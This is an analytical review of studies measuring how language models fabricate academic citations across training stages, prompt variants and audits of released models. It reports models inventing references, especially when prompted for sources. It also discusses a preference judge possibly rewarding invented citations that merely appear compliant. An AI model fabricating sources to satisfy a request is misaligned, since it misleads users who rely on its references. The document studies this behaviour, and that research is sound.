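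The limits are wider for the bare question alone. At least 70% of the nine post-trained checkpoints' answers to it contained a citation, compared with at most 60% of the three base models' answers. The real gap is probably much larger than ten points, because the base models could have reached 60% only if they never cited under any other prompt. Naboulsi has released the answers and result files, so calculating the exact figures would take little work.

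The questions themselves may ask for sources, which is a harder problem. Naboulsi's appendix includes the prompt templates but not the questions, though he elsewhere calls them "citation-elicitation" questions.

How he built the questions supports the same conclusion. He selected known and obscure items by how often other works cite a particular paper or court decision, and checked unanswerable items by searching for their titles. Each question therefore seems to be about one specific work, real or invented. If a question names a court case and asks what the judges decided, it is hard to answer without naming the case, and an extractor may count that as a citation.

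Under the bare question, 55% of answers to unanswerable items contained a fabricated citation, compared with 16% for known items (both figures include the base models). Inventing a study when asked for one that doesn't exist is a different fault from adding an invented study to an explanation of why onions make people cry. Both faults may come from the same training, but these data can't establish that for the second.

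The rates by stage show that post-trained checkpoints cite far more than base models when the subject is a particular piece of literature. They don't measure how often either would cite on an everyday question.

### Why base models are a difficult baseline

Naboulsi notes that his base checkpoints often repeat the prompt, and that the original three mostly stop citing when asked for citations. He therefore attributes their low citation rates partly to a failure to follow instructions, and does not treat them as evidence of restraint.

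This means post-training may only get the model to answer. The citing rate doesn't distinguish base model replies that answer without citing from replies that don't answer at all. If every citation from the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell in a genuine answer, and only 27% of its replies were genuine answers, then it already cited as often per answer as the final Tülu 3 8B model. For the 70B base model, the share of genuine answers would have to be 22%. Both shares seem possible for models that repeat questions and drift into new ones. For OLMo 2, the share would have to be 7%, which is much less likely.

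Labelling a few hundred base replies as answers or non-answers could settle this. A better test would be to give the base and SFT checkpoints the same worked examples before each question. But neither test would explain the rise at DPO, because the SFT checkpoints before it already behave as assistants.

Under the bare question, the Qwen2.5-72B base model fabricated a citation in 47.8% of its answers, so it cited in at least that share of them. This rate was higher than the 39.5% average for the nine original post-trained checkpoints and the rates for the other base models, which were 7.4% (OLMo 2), 17.0% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 23.0% (Llama-3.1-70B). When the prompt requested citations, the Qwen model's rate rose to 71.7%.

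Naboulsi doesn't know why this model behaves like an assistant. Its developers may have included question-and-answer style text in its original training, in which case a model labeled "base" has already had some of what other developers do in post-training. Or frequent citing may come from ordinary text alone, given a large enough model or the right mix of documents. Llama-3.1-70B is nearly as large and cites much less, so size alone doesn't seem to be enough.

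One base model in four already cited heavily, and a large gap between base model and assistant isn't universal. The paper doesn't report citation rates for the three added checkpoints, so we can't tell how much citing post-training added in the Qwen family.

### What changed between the checkpoints

When citing rises during a training stage, different parts of that stage could be the cause. Lambert and colleagues published test scores for the same Tülu 3 checkpoints, and these scores make some explanations more plausible than others. IFEval measures instruction following. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline model's, adjusted for answer length. The safety score is an average over six tests.

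| Checkpoint | Citing rate | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B SFT | 61.5% | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| 8B DPO | 79.8% | 81.1 | 33.5 | 87.2 |
| 8B final | 80.3% | 82.4 | 34.5 | 85.5 |
| 70B SFT | 66.6% | 82.1 | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| 70B DPO | 84.1% | 82.6 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
| 70B final | 84.2% | 83.2 | 49.8 | 88.3 |

If models cite more because they have become better at following instructions, their citing rates and instruction-following scores should rise together. They do in the 8B series. In the 70B series, DPO raised the citing rate by 17.5 points but the IFEval score by only half a point. IFEval covers a narrow set of instructions, such as how many paragraphs to write, but this is still evidence that better instruction following doesn't explain the 17.5-point increase.

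AlpacaEval 2 scores match the citing rate more closely, with a large jump at DPO and almost no change afterwards. This is expected if references helped answers win comparisons, but anything that changed mainly at DPO would show the same pattern, so the match is only suggestive.

#### Safety data

No stage trains on the safety data alone, so SFT could have raised citing through its safety examples, its other examples, or both. At DPO, citing rose while the safety score fell by 5.9 points in the 8B series and 5.4 in the 70B, which makes safety training an unlikely cause of the second increase. The safety examples could still have taught a cautious style with more references without improving the safety score.

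#### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 training data are public, so researchers could search them for references, but Naboulsi studied only the models' outputs. About half of the SFT prompts in the published Tülu 3 list are mathematics or programming tasks, in which people rarely cite anything. References are more likely in the prompts from conversations with GPT-4, those on scientific literature, and the roughly 17,000 from two collections of conversations and instructions written by people.

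In the pool of DPO prompts, mathematics and programming drop to about 12%, while conversations with GPT-4 rise from 11% to 24% and scientific literature from 1% to 4%. The exact mix differs between the 8B and 70B models. A larger share of DPO examples therefore concerns subjects in which a reference could appear. Citing might have risen at this stage because of the subjects rather than preference learning.

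DPO could also increase citation because of where the answer pairs came from. Lambert and colleagues generated answers with their SFT model and with other language models, then compared them. If the judge usually preferred the other models' answers for their accuracy, and those answers also happened to cite more, DPO would train the new model to cite more even if the judge gave references no weight. The habit would then still come from other assistants, but through a different stage of training.

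It would help to count how many demonstrations on factual questions contain a reference. Imitation is a sufficient explanation if the share is close to the 61.5% and 66.6% that the SFT checkpoints produced, but not if it is only a few percent. It would also help to count the references in preferred and rejected answers, with a separate count for pairs in which the same model wrote both. If the preferred answers in those pairs contain more references, that would point to the judge as the source of the difference, since it couldn't come from one model citing more than another.

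#### The last stage

It is less surprising that citing stops rising at the final Tülu 3 stage, because the RLVR reward didn't depend on references.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found something similar in models that search for documents before they answer. It examined how often such models attach a citation to a statement after the fact, when the cited passage isn't where the statement came from, and compared agents trained with RLVR with the assistant they started from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For one agent, Search-R1, the difference ranged from −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points over four sets of questions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The reward depended on the final answer and not on the citation. Although the property is different, the result supports the same reading, that training with a checkable reward tends to leave citing unchanged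 when the reward doesn't depend on it.

### Other series of checkpoints

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements of citing rates on a newer series of models. Researchers have tracked other behaviour through the same kinds of training stages, and the results suggest that the pattern for citing may not be general.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traced confident errors through the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoints and through a second series, based on Mistral 7B, that ends with DPO. According to the paper, SFT, DPO and RLVR all amplify these errors. If that is right, the last stage can make a model more confident in its mistakes even though it doesn't change how often the model cites sources.

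*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used OLMo 3 to study how models weigh the sources they are given. The model's score for telling coherent descriptions of a method from incoherent ones fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.61 after the second of two rounds of RLVR. The equivalent score for fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout.

Post-training can also reduce a habit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted long dashes in essays by several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3 8B. The base model used 0.49 per 1,000 words, Meta's own assistant version used none, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62. Each model wrote only ten essays per condition, but the contrast shows that different recipes can increase or reduce the same surface feature. A developer who preferred answers without references could presumably train a model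 to cite less than its base. Naboulsi's three full series all come from one institute, so they show only the effects of that institute's recipes.

OLMo 3 would be a good model family on which to repeat the study, because one of its training lines skips SFT. If models from that line cite sources as often as those trained with SFT, SFT demonstrations can't be necessary for citation, and the behavior must come from the base model or from learning to answer questions.

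## The same model with and without a request for sources

Two successive checkpoints differ in everything the model learned between them, so a rise in citing can have many causes. If the same model answers a question with and without a request for sources, and always picks the most likely next word, any difference between its answers comes from the request. But the comparison gives only indirect evidence about which training made the model react that way.

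### Four versions of each question

Naboulsi ran this experiment with the same 900 questions and twelve checkpoints as in his comparison of stages. Each checkpoint was given each question in four ways: alone, with a request for at least two academic citations, with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, and with a request for at least three paragraphs that didn't mention sources. The citation request also specified a format of authors, year, title, and venue or DOI.

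The figures below are averages over all twelve checkpoints. The last three columns show the share of answers to each kind of question that contain at least one fabricated citation.

| Added to the question | Citing rate | Citations per answer | Known works | Obscure works | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.7% | 0.87 | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Request for two citations | 66.6% | 1.48 | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
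| Permission to be uncertain | 31.9% | 0.46 | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Request for a longer answer | 70.2% | 0.97 | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |

Asking for at least two citations barely changed how often the model cited anything. Among answers with citations, the average number rose from 1.3 with the bare question to 2.2 with the request.

These averages combine base and post-trained checkpoints, which reacted differently. Naboulsi doesn't publish separate citing rates for the two groups under each prompt, but they can be estimated from his totals. Across all prompts, about half of the base models' citing answers contained a fabrication. If that was also true under each prompt, the post-trained checkpoints cited in about 79% of their answers to the bare question and 87% when asked for sources, and their citations per answer rose from about 1.0 to 1.9. Without that assumption, the share of answers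 with citations could be anywhere from 74% to 85% for the bare question and from 77% to 88% with the request. Post-trained models therefore certainly gave more citations when asked for sources, and they probably cited in a larger share of answers, though the overlapping ranges leave that uncertain.

### The effect on fabrication

The fabrication rate changed much more than the citing rate did. In post-trained checkpoints, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% for the question alone to 73.7% when the prompt also requested sources. In base checkpoints, it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. These estimates come from a statistical model that gives each kind of question equal weight. The raw rates moved in the same directions, from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained checkpoints and from 15.8% to 2.5% in base checkpoints.

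The request for sources raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained checkpoints and lowered it by 8.3 points in base ones. The difference between these changes, called the interaction, was 47.8 points. It was at least 42 points in each of the three fields. Without the correction to the database verdicts, it was 33.5 points.

The fall in the base models accounts for 8.3 of those points, but it is poor evidence of caution because these models mostly stopped citing sources when asked for them. The 39.5-point rise in the post-trained checkpoints is more informative.

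It is also the more stable one. With the three extra checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points and the rise in post-trained checkpoints was 39.8, but the base models now fell by only 1.8 points on average. The Qwen2.5-72B base model accounts for the difference. Its raw fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, while the other three base models dropped to 7.2% or less. This rise of 24 points is close to the 29 points in the original post-trained checkpoints, so a model can react this way to a request for sources before it goes through a separate post-training stage.

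Asking for sources increased fabrication most on questions about known works, where the share of answers with a fabrication nearly tripled, from 16.2% to 44.9%. On unanswerable questions, it rose by less than six points. The prompt's demand for two citations may explain the difference. Each question about known works seems to concern a single one, which a model can often name correctly if it is famous, but the model may have to invent the other source. On an unanswerable question, the first citation is already a fabrication, so a second doesn't raise the share. Asking for only one citation would test this explanation.

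The wording may also have mattered in law, where fabrication rose from 17.9% to 53.7%. The obvious source for a question about a court decision is the decision itself, but a request for "academic citations" with a venue or DOI reads more like a request for journal articles.

### Longer answers and the Haiku pilot

The request for three paragraphs was a control to measure how much of the rise comes from longer answers. In post-trained checkpoints, it led to fabrication in an estimated 45.4% of answers, compared with 73.8% for the request for citations. Length doesn't explain this gap of 28.4 points (95% confidence interval 25.6 to 31.1). The control is probably strict, since it specifies a length and the request for citations doesn't.

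The gap shrinks to 12.6 points in Naboulsi's preregistered analysis, which accepts every citation the databases marked as real. The correction affects the two prompts unequally. Among answers that cited anything, unreviewed database verdicts could have hidden a fabrication in 26.4% of answers to the prompt requesting citations, but in only 14.6% of answers to the prompt requesting length. The 12.6-point gap is too low because the databases wrongly confirmed some citations, and the corrected gap of 28.4 points could be too high because the judge used for the correction sometimes calls real works fabricated. The true gap may well be between the two.

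The judge's shift in standards partway through the run doesn't seem to explain the result. In its first 16,500 verdicts, before the shift, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 8.6 compared with asking the question alone. Asking for a longer answer barely changed the odds.

An earlier pilot had the opposite result. Naboulsi gave the same four prompts to one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Both requests raised fabrication, but the request for length multiplied the odds by 6.25 and the request for citations by 2.79. Fabrication was about two percentage points lower with the request for citations than with the request for length in the statistical model, and about seven points lower in the raw rates.

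After the pilot, he set a rule for judging his hypothesis before he had the main results. A gap of at least five points in favour of the request for citations would support the hypothesis, and a gap of five points the other way would count against it. Under his first draft of the rule, no result could have counted against the hypothesis, and he rewrote it after this was criticised in two reviews. The main result easily met the threshold for support. But the main study includes no commercial model, so it can't show whether Haiku was an exception or whether other commercial assistants also respond more to a request for length than to one for citations. The separate effect of asking for citations is well supported only for these open models.

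### More citations or worse ones

More citing alone could explain much of the rise in fabrication. On the estimates above, post-trained checkpoints gave 1.3 citations per citing answer to the bare question, and about half of those answers contained a fabrication. If each citation had the same independent chance of being fabricated, that chance would be about 41%. At the same 41%, with 2.2 citations per citing answer and a citing rate of 87%, about 60% of all answers would contain a fabrication. The observed rate rose from 39.5% to 68.9%, so extra citing would account for roughly 70% of the rise even if no individual citation became less reliable. This share is probably too high, because fabrications tend to cluster on the questions where a model's knowledge is weakest.

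Naboulsi also adjusted statistically for the number of citations. Before this adjustment, asking the fifteen checkpoints for sources multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. After it, this ratio fell to 2.28 (1.48 in the registered analysis).

The adjusted ratio of 2.28 shows that the number of citations matters a great deal, but it doesn't divide the request's effect into a part due to quantity and a direct part due to a greater tendency to fabricate. The request causes the extra citations, so holding their number fixed removes part of the request's effect. The outcome also depends on the number mechanically, since a single fabrication is enough to count an answer as fabricated. And answers with equal numbers of citations may not be comparable, because a model that cites two sources unprompted may recall the literature better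 than one that cites two because the prompt required them.

Asking for more citations doesn't always make each one less reliable. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 research questions and asked for references from memory under five prompts. The standard prompt asked for five citations, and another asked for eight in a short literature survey. The share of citations that a database search confirmed rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet, stayed about the same for GPT-4o, and fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5-14B. A model that can recall more of the literature may be able to fill a larger quota with real works, though the survey format may also have led Claude to cite better-known ones.

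### Permission to be uncertain

Telling a model that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation changed the citing rate more than any other prompt did. The rate fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, even though the instruction mentions sources.

The reduction was partly selective. Fabrication fell by 29% on known works, 72% on obscure works and 75% on unanswerable questions. If the instruction had simply made models cite less, it should have fallen by about the same proportion on all three. (Naboulsi writes that the largest drop was on obscure works, but his table shows it on unanswerable questions.) Among answers that cited anything, the share with a fabrication fell from about a half to about a third.

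The share of answers that cited something and contained no detected fabrication fell from about 34% to about 21%, so the instruction also removed many citations that were probably sound. The benefit varied widely between checkpoints. The fabrication figures for this prompt deserve more caution than the others, since this is the one where the judge's drift may have had an uneven effect.

Other experiments show that models differ in how reliably they follow such an instruction. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 100 questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as an error. None of the models abstained by default. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so on all 100 questions, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 62. Because abstaining was always correct, the test can't distinguish a model that recognises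 missing evidence from one that merely declines when told to.

A prompt can produce abstention for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave three models logical-reasoning problems with "Unknown" as an available answer, then replaced that word with random ones such as "Triangular". The models chose the random word almost as often, with a difference of at most 6.2 percentage points. So part of the effect may come from offering any way to avoid answering. The uneven reductions in the citation experiment suggest that this isn't the whole explanation there, but a control with an irrelevant option would show how much it explains.

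### Whether obedience explains the effect

Naboulsi accepts that post-trained models may fabricate more sources when asked for them simply because they follow instructions better. The length control rules out longer answers as the cause, but it doesn't rule out better instruction following.

Several details fit well with the idea that the post-trained checkpoints were following instructions. When asked for two citations, they gave close to two. They cited much less when told not to guess, so obedience could explain both the increase and the decrease in citations. The base models, apart from Qwen, rarely complied with the request.

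Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt that restricted references to a range of publication years, typically about five years ending in 2025. At most 2.7% of citations fell outside the range under any prompt that set one. However, the share of citations that the databases could confirm dropped from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. A model can put a permitted year on any reference, but it can cite a real work from that year only if it has learned about one, and models have learned less about recent literature. Naser found a similar contrast in all ten of his models, which fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent" work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal" work. The confirmed shares in Zhao's study are probably too low, because the search left about half of all citations unresolved, but reallocating those citations didn't change the direction of the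 effects.

Commercial chatbots also respond to requests for sources, though they differ widely in how often they cite without one. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine of them on surgical information. ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two DeepSeek models gave no references unless asked. Grok 4, ChatGPT-5 Think and two Perplexity products gave them consistently, and Gemini did so in all but one answer. When asked, all nine gave references, and the average number rose significantly for six. Some of these products search the web, so their unprompted references may come more from the surrounding software than from the model. Still, the four widely used assistants that gave references only when asked behaved as the obedience explanation predicts.

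Answers can still be unreliable when the model isn't asked for sources. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compared 36 academic-style documents from four commercial systems. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references, while those from unconstrained prompts had more unsupported claims. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking for sources may partly replace unsourced claims with falsely sourced ones.

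Obedience to a request for sources explains the bare-question results less well. Given only the question, the post-trained checkpoints still fabricated a citation in 39.5% of answers. If those questions don't ask for sources, the models had no request to obey. But many of the questions may ask for sources in their own wording, so this result doesn't rule out obedience.

The two explanations may also describe the same training. Suppose a judge sees an instruction to give two citations, counts two in the answer and never looks them up. By preferring that answer, the judge rewards the model both for following the instruction and for appearing to have sources, and the model learns that an invented reference is enough to comply. In that case, changing the prompt can't show which explanation is right.

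Naboulsi never combined the request for two citations with permission to be uncertain, and a prompt that did so could help test whether plain obedience is responsible. If it is, a model given both instructions should give the sources it knows and admit where it has none. If the model still invents the second source, obedience alone is a poor explanation. A request for two named historical examples with dates would show whether models invent other details as readily when a prompt sets a quota. Researchers could also use his released answers to calculate the effect of the request separately at SFT and DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu series, scores for following instructions barely changed between those stages, so if obedience is the cause, the effect of the request should barely change either.

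## Comparisons of released models answering from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so outside researchers can't check whether post-training made these assistants cite more. They can only give the released assistants the same prompts and compare their references. These comparisons show how often a model invents a reference when a user asks for one. They are weak evidence about causes, because two released models usually differ in size, pretraining data and post-training.

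### Naser's audit of ten models

In one of the largest of these audits, Naser tested ten models without search. He says they come from seven developers but names only six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral). He left out very large systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so his results apply to small and mid-sized models.

His 101 topics came from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. For each topic, he asked every model three times for the most influential papers and three times for significant recent advances. He asked for at least eight papers per answer and included the instruction "Only cite papers you are confident exist."

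He looked up 69,557 citations in three databases. In his main results, he counts a citation as hallucinated if its match score is below 80 out of 100. He also reports the rates with a looser threshold of 65.

| Model | Citations | Hallucinated (threshold 80) | Hallucinated (threshold 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
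| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The prompt set a quota, so the number of citations mainly reflects how closely a model followed that instruction. Llama 4 Scout gave two and a half times as many citations as GPT-5-mini, but that is no reason to expect Scout to cite more in ordinary use.

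### Citations picked from a supplied list

Naser counts 41.7% of citations across all ten models as hallucinated at the main threshold. The rates for influential papers (55.0%) and recent papers (74.1%) are both higher, so the overall figure must also include citations from some other prompt with a lower rate.

The two requests can have produced at most about 52,800 citations, because even at the lower hallucination rate of 55.0%, that many would include all 29,028 that he counted as hallucinated. At least 16,800 citations, nearly a quarter of the total, therefore came from elsewhere.

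The appendix describes two other prompts. One, a control, produced no citations. The other listed papers on the topic and instructed the model to pick the five most relevant without adding any others.

The totals also suggest that the pooled rate includes these picks. Naser collected 15,150 answers, or 1,515 per model. The two requests account for 606 and the control for 303, which leaves 606 for the lists. A model that named eight papers from memory each time and picked five from each list would give 7,878 citations, and four of the ten models came within 3% of that. Naser doesn't say that his headline rates include the picks, but they almost certainly do.

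A model that copies a title from a list isn't citing from memory, and the listed papers were presumably real. Without those papers, the share of hallucinated citations at the main threshold would be about 65%, if the two requests produced similar numbers of citations.

This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which has the lowest rate. Even if all 3,555 of its citations came from memory, it gave fewer than six per request, and Naser asked for eight. If it picked five papers from a list every time, those account for 3,030 of its citations, and it named less than one paper per request from memory, so its 11.4% would mostly measure how well it copies.

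Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano to cite only when they are confident. That would explain the low counts, but so would truncated answers or references in a format his parser missed. He has released the citation data, so readers should be able to calculate each model's rate without the lists.

He recommends trusting references on which several models agree, because titles that at least three models gave were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model gave. The lists may also have inflated this difference. Models that choose from the same list will often choose the same real papers, so their agreement is poor evidence about references that several models recall independently.

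### The matching threshold

The title is worth up to 60 of the 100 points in the match score. It earns a fraction of those points equal to the number of words shared by the model's title and the real one, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If a real title has ten different words and the model gives only the first five, as often happens when someone leaves out a subtitle, the title earns 30 points. Even with the other 40 points for the right authors and year, the citation scores 70, and Naser counts it as hallucinated.

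His own check suggests that many of the citations he counted as hallucinated are real. A language model with web search confirmed 71 of the 75 citations it examined that scored from 65 to 79, and citations in this range make up 58% of those he counted as hallucinated. Counting only scores below 65 lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, which is probably closer to the share of cited works that don't exist.

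The ranking changes too. Haiku 4.5's rate falls from 56.8% to 22.8%, and Kimi K2.5, with a slightly higher rate, becomes the worst model. GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth, and Llama 4 Scout climbs from ninth to sixth. Naser writes that the top three and bottom two models keep their places at either threshold, but this doesn't match his table.

A looser threshold isn't always better. Zhao and colleagues used a similar score and had people check 35 citations from their middle band, of which 4 were real, 16 were fabricated, and 15 remained unresolved. The difference may come from how the two studies compare titles. Zhao and colleagues' method gives a full score when every word of a shortened title appears in the real one, so a shortened but genuine title tends to pass. The titles left in the middle band are more often invented ones that resemble real titles. A citation that scores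 70 can therefore be probably real under one study's method but probably invented under another's.

Leaving the lists out of Naser's audit raises the hallucination rate, and loosening the threshold lowers it. If the lists supplied about 30,000 citations and all of them passed the looser threshold, about 31% of the citations from memory failed it. This estimate is rough, but it reflects citing from memory better than the 41.7% figure does.

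Even at 31%, the models invented many references, although Naser had told them to cite only papers they were confident exist. His prompt is close to a test that Naboulsi left out, which combines a quota with a warning against guessing. The models seem to have prioritized the quota over the warning, or to have assigned high confidence to works that don't exist. But Naser never said a shorter list was acceptable, so a model that was following instructions might have done the same.

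### Newer and larger models

Naser tested both an older model and its successor in two families. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. With the looser threshold, OpenAI's rate fell by 7.4 percentage points instead of 33.9, and Anthropic's rose by 3.6 instead of 8.0.

Both comparisons may also reflect a different mix of tasks. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini, so papers picked from lists probably make up a much larger share of its total. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer invented references over the same set of prompts (406 against 3,542 at the main threshold), but it is unclear whether the references it gives from memory are any more trustworthy.

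Haiku 4.5 had a higher failure rate than Haiku 3.5 mostly because it gave 1,015 fewer citations that passed the main threshold. It gave 3,885 that failed, only 104 more, so the higher rate does not reflect a large increase in invented references. If many of the missing citations were ones it could have picked from lists, its memory for references may not have become worse.

The larger model did better in both same-generation pairs that Naser compared. The rate was 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick versus 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and 11.4% for GPT-5-mini versus 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Both differences remain at the looser threshold.

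Topaz and colleagues found the same pattern in biomedicine. For every developer with models of different sizes, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references. Llama 4 Scout gave them in 2.2% of responses and Llama 4 Maverick in 36.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them in 13.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3 models ranged from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. A larger model can store more of the literature, which would explain the pattern, but developers may also train their larger models differently.

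Whether a model's weights were public made little difference in either study. In Naser's audit, fabrication rates were 41.3% for open models and 42.3% for closed ones. Topaz and colleagues found that the open model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 closed models, while OpenAI's two open models fabricated 78.6% and 89.2% of the time.

### Did safety training make Haiku 4.5 worse?

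Naser offers three possible reasons for Haiku 4.5's higher rate. Safety training may have made the model more cautious about stating facts but left it willing to give citations on request, with less knowledge behind them. Anthropic may have changed the training data in a way that removed bibliographic details. Or it may have missed the decline because it didn't test citations during development. Naser says he can't tell from his data which explanation is correct.

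The first explanation, if right, would be direct evidence that safety training can cause fabricated citations, but it is only a conjecture. Naser had no versions of Haiku with and without safety training to compare, and he didn't measure how cautious either model was. He also suggests that training for caution might explain why GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave fewer and better citations. Since he offers caution as a possible explanation for both the highest and the lowest fabrication rates in the audit, neither rate is much evidence of its effect.

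Haiku 4.5's behaviour in another study also fits the conjecture poorly. When Topaz and colleagues asked it for a missing reference, it declined in 14.9% of responses, explaining that it couldn't supply reliable details. Of the other 25 models, only Claude Opus 4.8 declined in more than 3%. Haiku's caution therefore sometimes led it to refuse, which prevents a fabricated citation. Naser's quota may have made refusing less likely, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither shows that caution increases fabrication.

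### The same models in other audits

Other researchers have audited some of the same models with different tasks. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for batches of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, and checked 331,809 of the references. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models filled in the citations missing from the same 63,944 passages. Topaz and colleagues accepted only references with an identifier that led to the right paper.

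The table gives the share of references that each study matched to a real work (for Topaz and colleagues, the share of responses with a verifiable reference).

| Model | Naser, threshold 80 | Naser, threshold 65 | Xu and colleagues | *Citing Less Critically* | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | not tested | 45.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 88.2% | 54.2% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
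| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6% | 82.0% | not tested | not tested | 2.2% |

Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy is either almost 90% or just over a third, depending on the study. The models' ranking varies less across studies than their accuracy does. DeepSeek-V3.1 does better than Maverick in every comparison except the one with Naser's looser threshold.

The ranking of developers is less consistent across studies. OpenAI models had the two lowest fabrication rates in Naser's audit and an Anthropic model had the highest, but Xu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.8% of its references and GPT-5 fabricated 50.9%. Naser tested only Anthropic's small Haiku models, while Sonnet is its mid-sized line. In *Citing Less Critically*, the match rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1 and 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A ranking based on one model per developer may reflect the size of the models the researchers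 chose more than how the developers train them.

#### Why the rates differ

The rates vary partly by subject. Naser's ranged from 26.6% for AI to 50.1% for structural engineering. Even within computer science, Xu and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model fabricated 2.6% of its references on computer vision and 52.5% in another category.

The references models give from memory also depend on how famous and how old the works are. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that models recommending references from memory favoured highly cited papers even more than human authors do. They are therefore well suited to requests for influential papers. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share of references that were fabricated rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025.

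The required format may also encourage models to invent references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) asked for references in a structured data format with no explanations, which left the model no way to answer "I don't know". Xu and colleagues also required a strict format, and they excluded answers that a program couldn't read, including about half of those from ByteDance's model.

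A single model's results can change with its settings. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references on each of 1,000 papers, first with low reasoning effort and then with high. More of the references could be verified at the high setting. An audit that uses each developer's default setting therefore partly compares those defaults. Xu and colleagues combined answers given with and without online search, so their rates don't strictly measure memory, though they found no consistent effect of search.

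Two studies of orthopaedics reported very different results for GPT-5. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the standard public version fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references when answering questions from a specialist exam, a broader measure because it includes misrepresented works. The first study also cites earlier work in which GPT-4o mini fabricated 7.9%, close to the rate for ChatGPT-5, but in Naser's audit GPT-4o-mini did much worse than GPT-5-mini. These studies used different prompts, accounts and browsing conditions, so none of them establishes how much OpenAI's models have improved.

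#### Larger and more recent models

Topaz and colleagues tested several of the larger models that Naser left out. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models in the study. Newer models may do better partly because their training data is more recent.

Finding a real paper and describing it correctly were separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct in 54.6% of responses, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.9%, mostly because it got the authors wrong. GPT-5.5 gave verifiable references in 75.8% of responses and got every detail correct in 48.1%.

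Large models also have trouble citing sources that support their claims. *HalluHard* (2026) told models to back up their factual claims with citations in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and an automated judge read the cited sources. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search. This rate can't be compared with the others because it includes cases where the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

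### Citing without a request

All of these audits used prompts that requested references, so their results can't show which models add references without being asked. Naser claims to have tested this with his control prompt. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference, so he concludes that fabrication comes from the prompt and isn't intrinsic to the models.

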